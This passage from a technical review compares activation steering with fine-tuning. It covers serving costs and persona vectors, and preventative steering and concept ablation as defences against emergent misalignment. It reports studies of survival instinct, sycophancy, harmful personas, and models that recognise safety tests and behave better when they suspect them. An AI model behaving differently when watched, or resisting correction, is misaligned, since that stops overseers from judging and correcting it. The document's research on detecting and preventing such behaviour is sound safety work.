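CAA adds its steering vector only after the user's prompt, so the cached prompt remains correct whatever the vector or its strength. To take advantage of this, the engine has to let steered and unsteered requests share the cached prompt. LoReFT edits the prompt's representations, which changes the keys and values in later layers, so the engine can't reuse them for another edit. If the steering strength changes partway through a conversation, the cached keys and values for earlier answers still reflect the old strength.

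### Steering inside a fast engine

Adding a vector takes one addition for each of its entries, which is negligible beside the billions of multiplications in the model. Most of the slowdown comes from interrupting an engine optimised to run without interruption. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, built steering into vLLM and timed it on a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used vectors of zeros so that steering would not change the length of the answers. The table shows how much throughput fell, calculated from the speeds they measured.

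| Edit at every token | Many requests, up to 128 tokens | Many requests, up to 2,048 tokens | One request, up to 128 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector in one layer | 10.3% | 4.2% | 10.6% | 13.6% |
| One vector in all 28 layers | 12.3% | 6.5% | 21.3% | 16.2% |
| Three vectors in all layers | 18.9% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 23.0% |

Editing 28 layers added at most about twice the overhead of editing one, so a large part of the slowdown comes from having steering switched on, however many layers are edited. Xu and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal, which is more accurate for large batches of long answers than for single requests. The fixed part would probably be a smaller share of the total on a bigger model.

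Older steering libraries are much slower than EasySteer. On large batches of long answers, EasySteer was 10.8 times as fast as pyreft, the library released with ReFT, and 22.3 times as fast as repeng. Much of the gap arises because the older libraries run on general research software with fixed batches. Running times from early steering papers are therefore a poor guide to how fast steering can be.

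Steering with one sparse autoencoder feature's direction takes the same time as adding any other vector, but running the autoencoder at every step takes longer. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) timed both on diffusion language models, which write text by revising many tokens together over a series of steps. A fixed vector added 0–3% to the time, and running the autoencoder added 5–51%. The 51% figure came from a model that used few, fast steps.

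Standard vLLM does not let users read or change activations. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in that lets them do both. Each request can set its own vector, layers and strength. The plug-in preserves CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of operations that the GPU can replay without waiting for instructions. Ko and colleagues say this keeps the overhead small but give no figure.

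None of these studies compares the speed of a fixed vector and an unmerged LoRA on the same model and engine. When throughput is converted to running time, one vector in EasySteer added 4–16% in a single layer and 7–27% in all layers, while a rank-64 LoRA added 37–49% in vLLM on an H100. But the EasySteer figures come from a much smaller model and a different processor, so they don't establish how large the vector's speed advantage is.

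### Search, data and testing

The compute reported for a steering vector usually leaves out the search for a layer and a strength. Adila and colleagues criticise steering research for relying on exhaustive trial and error. An engineer who tries 10 layers and 8 strengths, with 20 answers of 200 tokens for each combination, has to generate 1,600 answers, or 320,000 tokens. At 3,606 tokens per second this takes about a minute and a half, but a person or an LLM judge also has to score every answer. For 1,000 behaviours, the search takes about 25 hours of processor time and produces 1.6 million answers to score.

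Trained methods have fewer strengths to test but need a new training run for each setting. At 18 minutes per run, trying five learning rates takes an hour and a half. *ReFT* tuned which layers and token positions to edit, and whether different positions share one edit. The settings of trained methods may carry over between behaviours better than steering strengths do. Wu, Yu and colleagues, for example, tuned their trained methods on three concepts, then used the same settings for hundreds of others.

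Making the data can take longer than any other step. If a person needs five minutes to write an example, the 144 examples that AxBench provides for each concept would take 12 hours. A language model can write them much faster, but an engineer still has to check them. SteerScope showed that methods differ in how well they work with fewer examples.

A merged adapter has one fixed strength, so the engineer can test it in one round. If users can adjust the strength of a steering vector or a scaled LoRA update, the engineer has to test several values across the permitted range, because damage grows unevenly as strength increases.

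### Access to the model

Prompting requires only a text interface. Steering requires access to activations, which most commercial interfaces don't provide. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, but a company can offer it as a service without releasing them. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o this way, though they could not have added a vector to its activations. Users of closed models therefore often have to choose between prompting and whatever fine-tuning the company offers.

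People who run open models can use either parameter-efficient fine-tuning or steering, but LoRA has much better software support. Kliukovkin lists a dozen engines and deployment tools whose documentation covers LoRA adapters. Ostermann and colleagues write that steering still relies on custom code and manual tuning, and call for shared libraries of vectors and tested recipes for choosing layers.

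### Switching, adjusting and combining edits

An engineer can switch off a steering vector for the next request by not adding it. The same is true of an unmerged LoRA, except that the engine must recompute the cached text. To undo a merge, the engineer can subtract the LoRA update from the weights, or restore a stored copy of the original weights if rounding has destroyed information. After full fine-tuning, the engineer must reload the original model.

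Both families also allow different strengths for different users. The vLLM plug-in does this for steering vectors. Kliukovkin reports that llama.cpp, an engine popular on personal computers, can apply a different LoRA adapter and scale to each request, but can't batch requests whose adapters or scales differ. Changing the strength of a merged adapter requires merging it again.

Combining edits is simple as arithmetic. Two fixed vectors for the same layer and tokens add up to one vector, so the combination runs as fast as either alone. Two LoRA updates to the same matrix make one larger update:

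$$B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 = \begin{bmatrix} B_1 & B_2 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} A_1 \\ A_2 \end{bmatrix}$$

Two rank-8 adapters thus become one adapter of rank 16, which takes twice the storage of either.

The behaviours produced by separate edits may not combine neatly. If two steering vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding both moves the activation 1.3 units along each direction, 30% further than the engineer intended. Ostermann and colleagues report that several LoRA adapters are also difficult to combine cleanly. Testing combinations takes a lot of work as edits accumulate, since 20 edits make 190 possible pairs.

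### Where each cost dominates

The table uses Llama-3.1-8B for storage. The running times come from different models and engines, so they are rough guides and not a ranking.

| Method | Work to make one edit | Storage per behaviour | Extra running time | Main cost, and when it matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 100 tokens | Writing and testing | Under 1 KB, plus 13 MB of cache in use | Reading the prompt, once if cached | Cache space, when prompts are very long |
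| Difference in means | Forward passes | 8 KB | 4–16% for one layer | Search for layer and strength, when there are many behaviours |
| SAE feature | Choosing a feature | 8 KB | As above, or 5–51% if the SAE runs too | Training the SAE, when no public one exists |
| Trained vector | Forward and backward passes | 8 KB, or 262 KB for all layers | 4–16% for one layer, 7–27% for all | Data and training runs, when there are many behaviours |
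| LoReFT, rank 4, all layers | Forward and backward passes | 2.1 MB | Small, if it edits only the prompt | Search for layers and positions, when the task is new |
| LoRA, unmerged | Forward and backward passes | 42 MB at rank 8 | 10–49% for one rank-64 adapter | Running time, when users need different adapters |
| LoRA, merged | Forward and backward passes | 42 MB on disk, 16 GB in memory | None | Memory, when several variants run at once |
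| Full fine-tuning | Forward and backward passes, with gradients for every weight | 16 GB | None | Training memory always, storage when there are many variants |

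## Studies of sycophancy, harmful personas and other safety-relevant behaviour

SteerScope measured how steering towards other concepts affects safety. The studies below target safety-relevant traits directly, and several use steering and fine-tuning together.

### Steering and fine-tuning in Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues, who introduced contrastive activation addition, also ran an early comparison with fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the whole of Llama 2 7B Chat on the multiple-choice questions they had used to make their steering vectors. For each behaviour, they trained one copy on answers that showed it and another on the opposite answers. All versions then answered open-ended questions, and GPT-4 rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, on a scale up to 10. The table gives average ratings over 50 prompts, with vectors at strengths of 1 and −1.

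| Behaviour | Unaltered | Vector added | Fine-tuned towards | Fine-tuned towards, vector added | Vector subtracted | Fine-tuned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 3.42 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Accepting correction | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 | 2.30 | 1.60 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 5.80 | 2.60 | 3.96 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 6.16 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
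| Survival instinct | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 8.80 | 4.28 | 0.00 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Refusal | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.42 | 4.60 | 4.34 |

Fine-tuning produced more of the target behaviour than the steering vector did in five of the seven cases. The clearest exception was sycophancy, where the fine-tuned model learned to pick sycophantic options but showed no sycophancy in its open-ended answers, whereas the vector slightly raised the sycophancy rating. The refusal vector changed almost nothing, and subtracting the coordination vector raised coordination, so the paper's claim that steering carried over to open-ended answers in every case is too generous.

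Adding a vector to a fine-tuned model could increase or decrease three behaviours (accepting correction, hallucination and preferring immediate rewards) more than fine-tuning alone. The researchers did not tune the learning rate or the length of training, and they note that the vector would add less if the fine-tuning were better. They also trained on answer letters and tested on free text, which probably hurt fine-tuning more than steering. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two processors, and computing a vector took less than five minutes on one.

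### Directions in weight space

Subtraction can also give a direction in the weights. *Editing models with task arithmetic* defines a task vector as a fine-tuned model's weights minus the original weights:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_0$$

Adding the task vector $\tau$ to a model's weights improves its performance on the task, and subtracting it worsens that performance. Task vectors for different tasks can also be added together.

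Two opposite fine-tunes, like those of Panickssery and colleagues, would give a contrastive version:

$$\tau_+ - \tau_- = (\theta_+ - \theta_0) - (\theta_- - \theta_0) = \theta_+ - \theta_-$$

Subtracting one fine-tune's weight changes from another's is the weight-space counterpart of a difference in means. Changes that the two fine-tunes share, such as a habit of answering with a single letter, cancel out, and the engineer can scale what remains. The resulting weight update can express more than a steering vector, but it takes more work because the engineer has to train two models to get one direction.

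### Extracting a persona vector

A persona vector is a difference-in-means vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy or malice. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method for finding these vectors in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the method's main novelty is automation, because the only input is a written description of the trait.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, followed this pipeline closely, except that they started from a prompt requesting the trait. A language model wrote 50 questions likely to bring out the trait and five pairs of system prompts, one in each pair asking for the trait and the other for its opposite. The model under study answered every question ten times under each prompt, and an LLM judge scored the resulting 5,000 answers from 0 to 100. The researchers kept a pair of answers only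 if the one given under the trait prompt scored at least 50 for the trait, the one given under the opposite prompt scored below 50, and both were coherent.

The researchers then averaged the activations over each answer's tokens and took the difference between the means of the two sets of answers. Unlike CAA, which compares single letters that researchers supplied, this method compares whole answers that the model wrote.

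The vector can also serve as a gauge. If $\hat e$ is the vector scaled to length 1, an engineer can compare a model's average activations before and after fine-tuning:

$$\text{shift} = \hat e \cdot (\bar h_{\text{after}} - \bar h_{\text{before}})$$

If the average position along $\hat e$ rises from 1.2 to 3.0, the shift is 1.8, a sign that training has strengthened the trait. The engineer can also take this measurement on candidate training answers before training, to find those most likely to push the model towards the trait. Both uses depend on how well the vector represents the trait. A direction that accompanies a trait may also accompany something else, and ITI's probes showed that the best direction for detecting a property can be a poor one for changing it.

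### Steering towards a trait during training

Engineers can counter an unwanted trait by subtracting its persona vector while the model runs. In preventative steering, they instead add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The finished model then shows less of the trait than it would have if fine-tuned without steering.

A simplified calculation explains why. Suppose the training answers fit best when activations move $t$ units along the trait's direction, and the engineer supplies $\alpha$ of those units. Training only has to produce the rest:

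$$\text{shift learned by the weights} = t - \alpha$$

With $t = 5$ and no steering, the weights learn the full 5 units. If the engineer supplies 3, the weights learn the other 2, which remain once the vector is removed. If the engineer supplies 7, the weights learn a shift of −2, and the model ends up with less of the trait than it started with. Real models are not this linear, but the calculation also shows why useful learning can survive. The vector is the same for every example, so it can't supply new facts or skills, and the weights still have to learn those.

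Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training makes a model broadly malicious. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rank-32 LoRA on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, adding an "evil" vector during training. They compared this with mixing in ordinary instruction data equal to 5% of the training set. The best version of the mixing method left out refusals and chose examples to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

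| Training data | General questions, no defence | General, vector | General, chosen data | Same subject, no defence | Same subject, vector | Same subject, chosen data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 51.3 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 29.7 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 18.2 |

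Both defences removed about 95% of the general misalignment. The researchers wanted the behaviour to remain in the training subject itself, which would show that a model could still learn from a customer's data. The chosen data did better by that standard, because the vector suppressed much of the effect of the legal, medical and security training. However, the vector led to fewer incoherent answers on general questions, an average of 4%, compared with 13% with the chosen data and 18% without a defence. Each figure comes from a single training run.

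When the model learned from example answers, the vector did no harm on benign datasets. Accuracy on questions in Faroese rose from 41.6% to 48.8%, and repeated runs confirmed an improvement. Extracting the vector took less than an hour on one processor.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the evil vector stopped the model from improving. Without a defence, training raised a three-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on school mathematics from 66.3% to 90.7%. When Kaczér and colleagues added the vector at strength 1, the model ended at 66.0%, and at strength 5 it fell to 38.3%. Mixing in safe data left the gain intact. The vector probably interfered because in reinforcement learning the model learns from answers it writes while steered, so the vector changes the training data as well as the activations. The test set had only 100 problems, but the scores are averages over three runs and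 the differences are large.

### Steering during training or afterwards

Steering after training needs no new training run, but it counteracts everything the model has learned along the steered direction, including things the engineer wants to keep. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) tested it unusually directly by comparing it with preventative steering at an equal level of hallucination. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, using 20 rephrased questions and answers for each. Such training can make a model hallucinate more because, given what it has already learned, a new true fact looks the same as an invented one.

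Before training, the model answered 6% of questions about the new facts correctly, and ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 93%. Steering either during or after training could bring hallucination back to its original level. Steering after training lowered accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially reduced general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. Steering during training gave 79% accuracy, and MMLU scores held up.

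The same researchers tried preventative steering on clean medical data, which does not normally encourage bad traits. MMLU scores barely changed, while sycophancy and hallucination fell from modest levels to almost zero. An engineer could therefore use the method as a precaution, although MMLU mainly tests knowledge and the method might still harm other abilities.

Preventative steering may also weaken refusals. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three models on data that taught either hallucination or sycophancy, while adding the vector for that trait at strengths from 0 to 3. Without steering, the fine-tuned models showed the trait 89–100% of the time. The study also measured how often each model carried out harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test.

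| Model | Trait | Trait at strength 3 (%) | Harmful requests fulfilled, no steering (%) | Harmful requests fulfilled, strength 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8 | 20 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
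| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |

The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. The change in refusals was an improvement, but it may mostly have undone damage from fine-tuning on the hallucination examples, which had left the models very willing to help with harmful requests. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects that differed between tests. On Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench results did not change, but compliance with unsafe prompts on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU and coherence scores hardly changed in any of these experiments, so checking only those would have missed all the shifts in refusals.

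Tang and colleagues also removed much less of the target trait than the other studies did. This may be partly because they steered a single layer at strengths up to 3, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer and Kaczér and colleagues used a strength of 5. Each of Tang and colleagues' results comes from one run.

### Removing directions during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, blocks an unwanted concept where preventative steering supplies it. During training, the engineer removes the part of each activation that lies in the concept's subspace:

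$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^\top h$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Gradients pass through the same projection, so changing activations along those directions doesn't reduce the loss, and the model has to fit the data some other way. The engineer removes the projection after training, so the finished model runs at its normal speed.

Finding the directions takes the most work. In the original method, as Riché and colleagues describe it, researchers fine-tune a model, compute how its activations have changed and take the principal components of the difference, or use SAE features. A person or a language model then reads the texts that activate each candidate most strongly and picks the candidates that represent the unwanted concept. CAFT therefore uses both families of methods, since one fine-tune supplies the directions and those directions then constrain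 another fine-tune.

Riché and colleagues compared CAFT, preventative steering and several alternatives in nine experiments with models from five families. In each experiment, the training data showed one trait the model should learn and another it should not. For example, one dataset gave dangerous advice on extreme sports in French, and the aim was to train the model to answer in French without becoming malicious. This is a stricter test than checking only whether a method suppresses misalignment, because a method could pass that check by preventing the model from learning anything.

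Their own method, the inoculation adapter, is a LoRA version of preventative steering. They train a LoRA on the unwanted trait, freeze it, attach it while a second LoRA learns the task, and then discard the first. A simple version suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than preventative steering did. A version with trained gates, which adjust the frozen adapter's strength for each token, kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted one more. CAFT did worse than preventative steering on average.

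The margins are uncertain because results varied widely between the nine experiments. The comparison gave preventative steering, one of the older methods, some advantage, because the researchers picked the best of three persona vectors for it in four of the experiments and did no such selection for their own adapters. However, their version of CAFT, unlike the original, takes its directions from the inoculation adapter.

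Adapters had their clearest advantage with traits that a prompt could not bring out. In one experiment, the model had to learn French from text in a letter-shifting cipher without learning to write in the cipher. No prompt could make the untrained model use the cipher, so there were no good examples for computing a persona vector, but a LoRA could learn the cipher. The adapters worked in all three experiments of this kind. Preventative steering worked in two, but failed to reduce sycophancy in a base model that did not follow instructions reliably.

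A prompt can serve the same purpose as the vector or the adapter. In inoculation prompting, researchers add a system prompt requesting the bad trait during training and remove it afterwards. But the model may learn to show the trait whenever it sees a similar prompt. Riché and colleagues found that instructions such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" could bring the misalignment back. They found no such triggers with the simple adapter. *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation* reports a similar benefit for vectors, which led to less sycophancy than inoculation prompting when the researchers restored the training prompt.

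Other researchers have found that timing also matters when removing features. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), a model had learned to produce the content that its training data warned against. With four SAE features set to zero at inference, it still produced this content at a rate of 88%. Fine-tuning with the features held at zero reduced the rate to 0%, with a modest loss in programming ability. The paper's explanation is that the model had spread the association over many features, which only training could undo. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses a softer constraint, a penalty that applies only when training pushes chosen features further towards misalignment than in the original model. Misalignment could still return with longer training.

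Stopping training early is a simpler alternative to all of these defences. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned large models on insecure code and found that, where emergent misalignment appeared, models had first learned 93% of the task on average and 75% in the worst case. Stopping early needs no vector, but someone has to test the model repeatedly during training to know when to stop.

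### Repairing a model that is already misaligned

After harmful fine-tuning, an engineer can try to repair a model by fine-tuning it again or steering it. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* tested both methods on a model that handles images and text. Harmful LoRA training had raised the model's misalignment score to 70.7. Another round of fine-tuning, on harmless answers, lowered the score to 40.8. A steering vector lowered it by less, and neither method restored the original model.

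*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) is more favourable to steering. It applies an honesty direction selectively, token by token, and reports that the same direction also helps against emergent misalignment, on an honesty benchmark and in a multi-agent deception game.

Engineers can also write a steering edit into the weights, but later training may cancel its effect. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested this on five models with up to 14 billion parameters. The changes to the weights survived further fine-tuning even in runs where the original behaviour came back. Confirming that an edit is still in the weights therefore does not show that it still works, and the paper recommends retesting the behaviour after any further training.

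### How developers use steering

The best-documented use of steering at a large developer is in testing models. Models increasingly recognise safety tests, and a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test may behave worse in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

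Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used steering to examine how the model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the researchers took directions from SAE features and from contrasting statements that a scenario was real or fictional. Suppressing these directions made the model mention tests much less often and, as Transformer reported in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, increased misaligned behaviour in some cases. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the effects in scenarios designed to tempt the model and in longer audits, and the system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes the same kind of experiment. The later card for Claude Sonnet 5 says that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

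If steering makes a model more misaligned, the model may have been behaving well because it suspected a test, or the vector may have damaged its judgement in general. Researchers can tell these apart by adding unrelated vectors of the same length and checking whether misalignment rises as much.

A prompt can reduce signs of evaluation awareness more than steering does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a marker when it appears to be in a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not a test nearly eliminated the marker, and steering vectors were less effective. Telling the model that it was in real use had a much weaker effect than telling it that it was not in a test. Without such a marker, researchers would find it harder to know whether the model believed the prompt.

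Steering can also help researchers look for failures. Panickssery and colleagues suggested using steering vectors to bring out behaviour that safety training has hidden. Bas and Novak later used steering to raise hallucination scores more than 60 points above those achieved by prompting. Such tests can tolerate some incoherent answers, and nobody outside the laboratory sees the side effects.

In a product, every affected user gets the side effects, which may be one reason why public examples are rare. Anthropic planned one for Claude Fable 5, which was to give less effective help with developing frontier AI models without users being told. The model's *System Card* named prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as possible methods, and Anthropic estimated that the change would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After strong criticism, Anthropic dropped the hidden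 safeguards within 48 hours, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and such requests now visibly go to an older model. The plan is weak evidence that steering is ready for ordinary products, because its purpose was to make the model less capable.

### Whether steering can express what data cannot

The main argument for steering as a safety tool is that it can act directly on a model's internal concepts, which training examples can specify only indirectly. Suppose a developer wants a model to behave as if it did not suspect it was being tested. Training it on answers that never mention tests may teach it only not to mention its suspicion. Suppressing the internal direction that represents the suspicion is meant to reduce the suspicion itself. More generally, many different changes to a model can fit the same training data, and steering with a fixed vector allows fewer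 of them.

This argument applies better to SAE features than to vectors from contrasting prompts, because a developer who can write prompts that elicit a concept can already express it in words. The cipher experiment also counts against the idea that steering can control behaviour that training data cannot, because a LoRA could learn the unwanted behaviour even when prompts could not elicit it.

The usual objection to steering is that prompting and fine-tuning work better in practice. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a small study, compared prompts with a commercial steering tool that automatically chose SAE features based on a written request. It tested ten goals, such as being funny or professional, on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Prompts matched or beat steering on most goals without making the text less coherent, while the tool lowered coherence by about 0.6 points on a five-point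 scale. Combining the two produced the target behaviour most strongly but did not avoid the loss of coherence. None of the goals concerned safety, and the tool has since changed.

Preventative steering supports the argument better, because the vector separates two things that the training data mix together, such as new facts and a readiness to invent facts. Data can sometimes have the same effect, as Kaczér and colleagues found with selected instruction data. But they needed several deliberately misaligned models to compare against when choosing those examples, so their method also relied on more than the customer's data.
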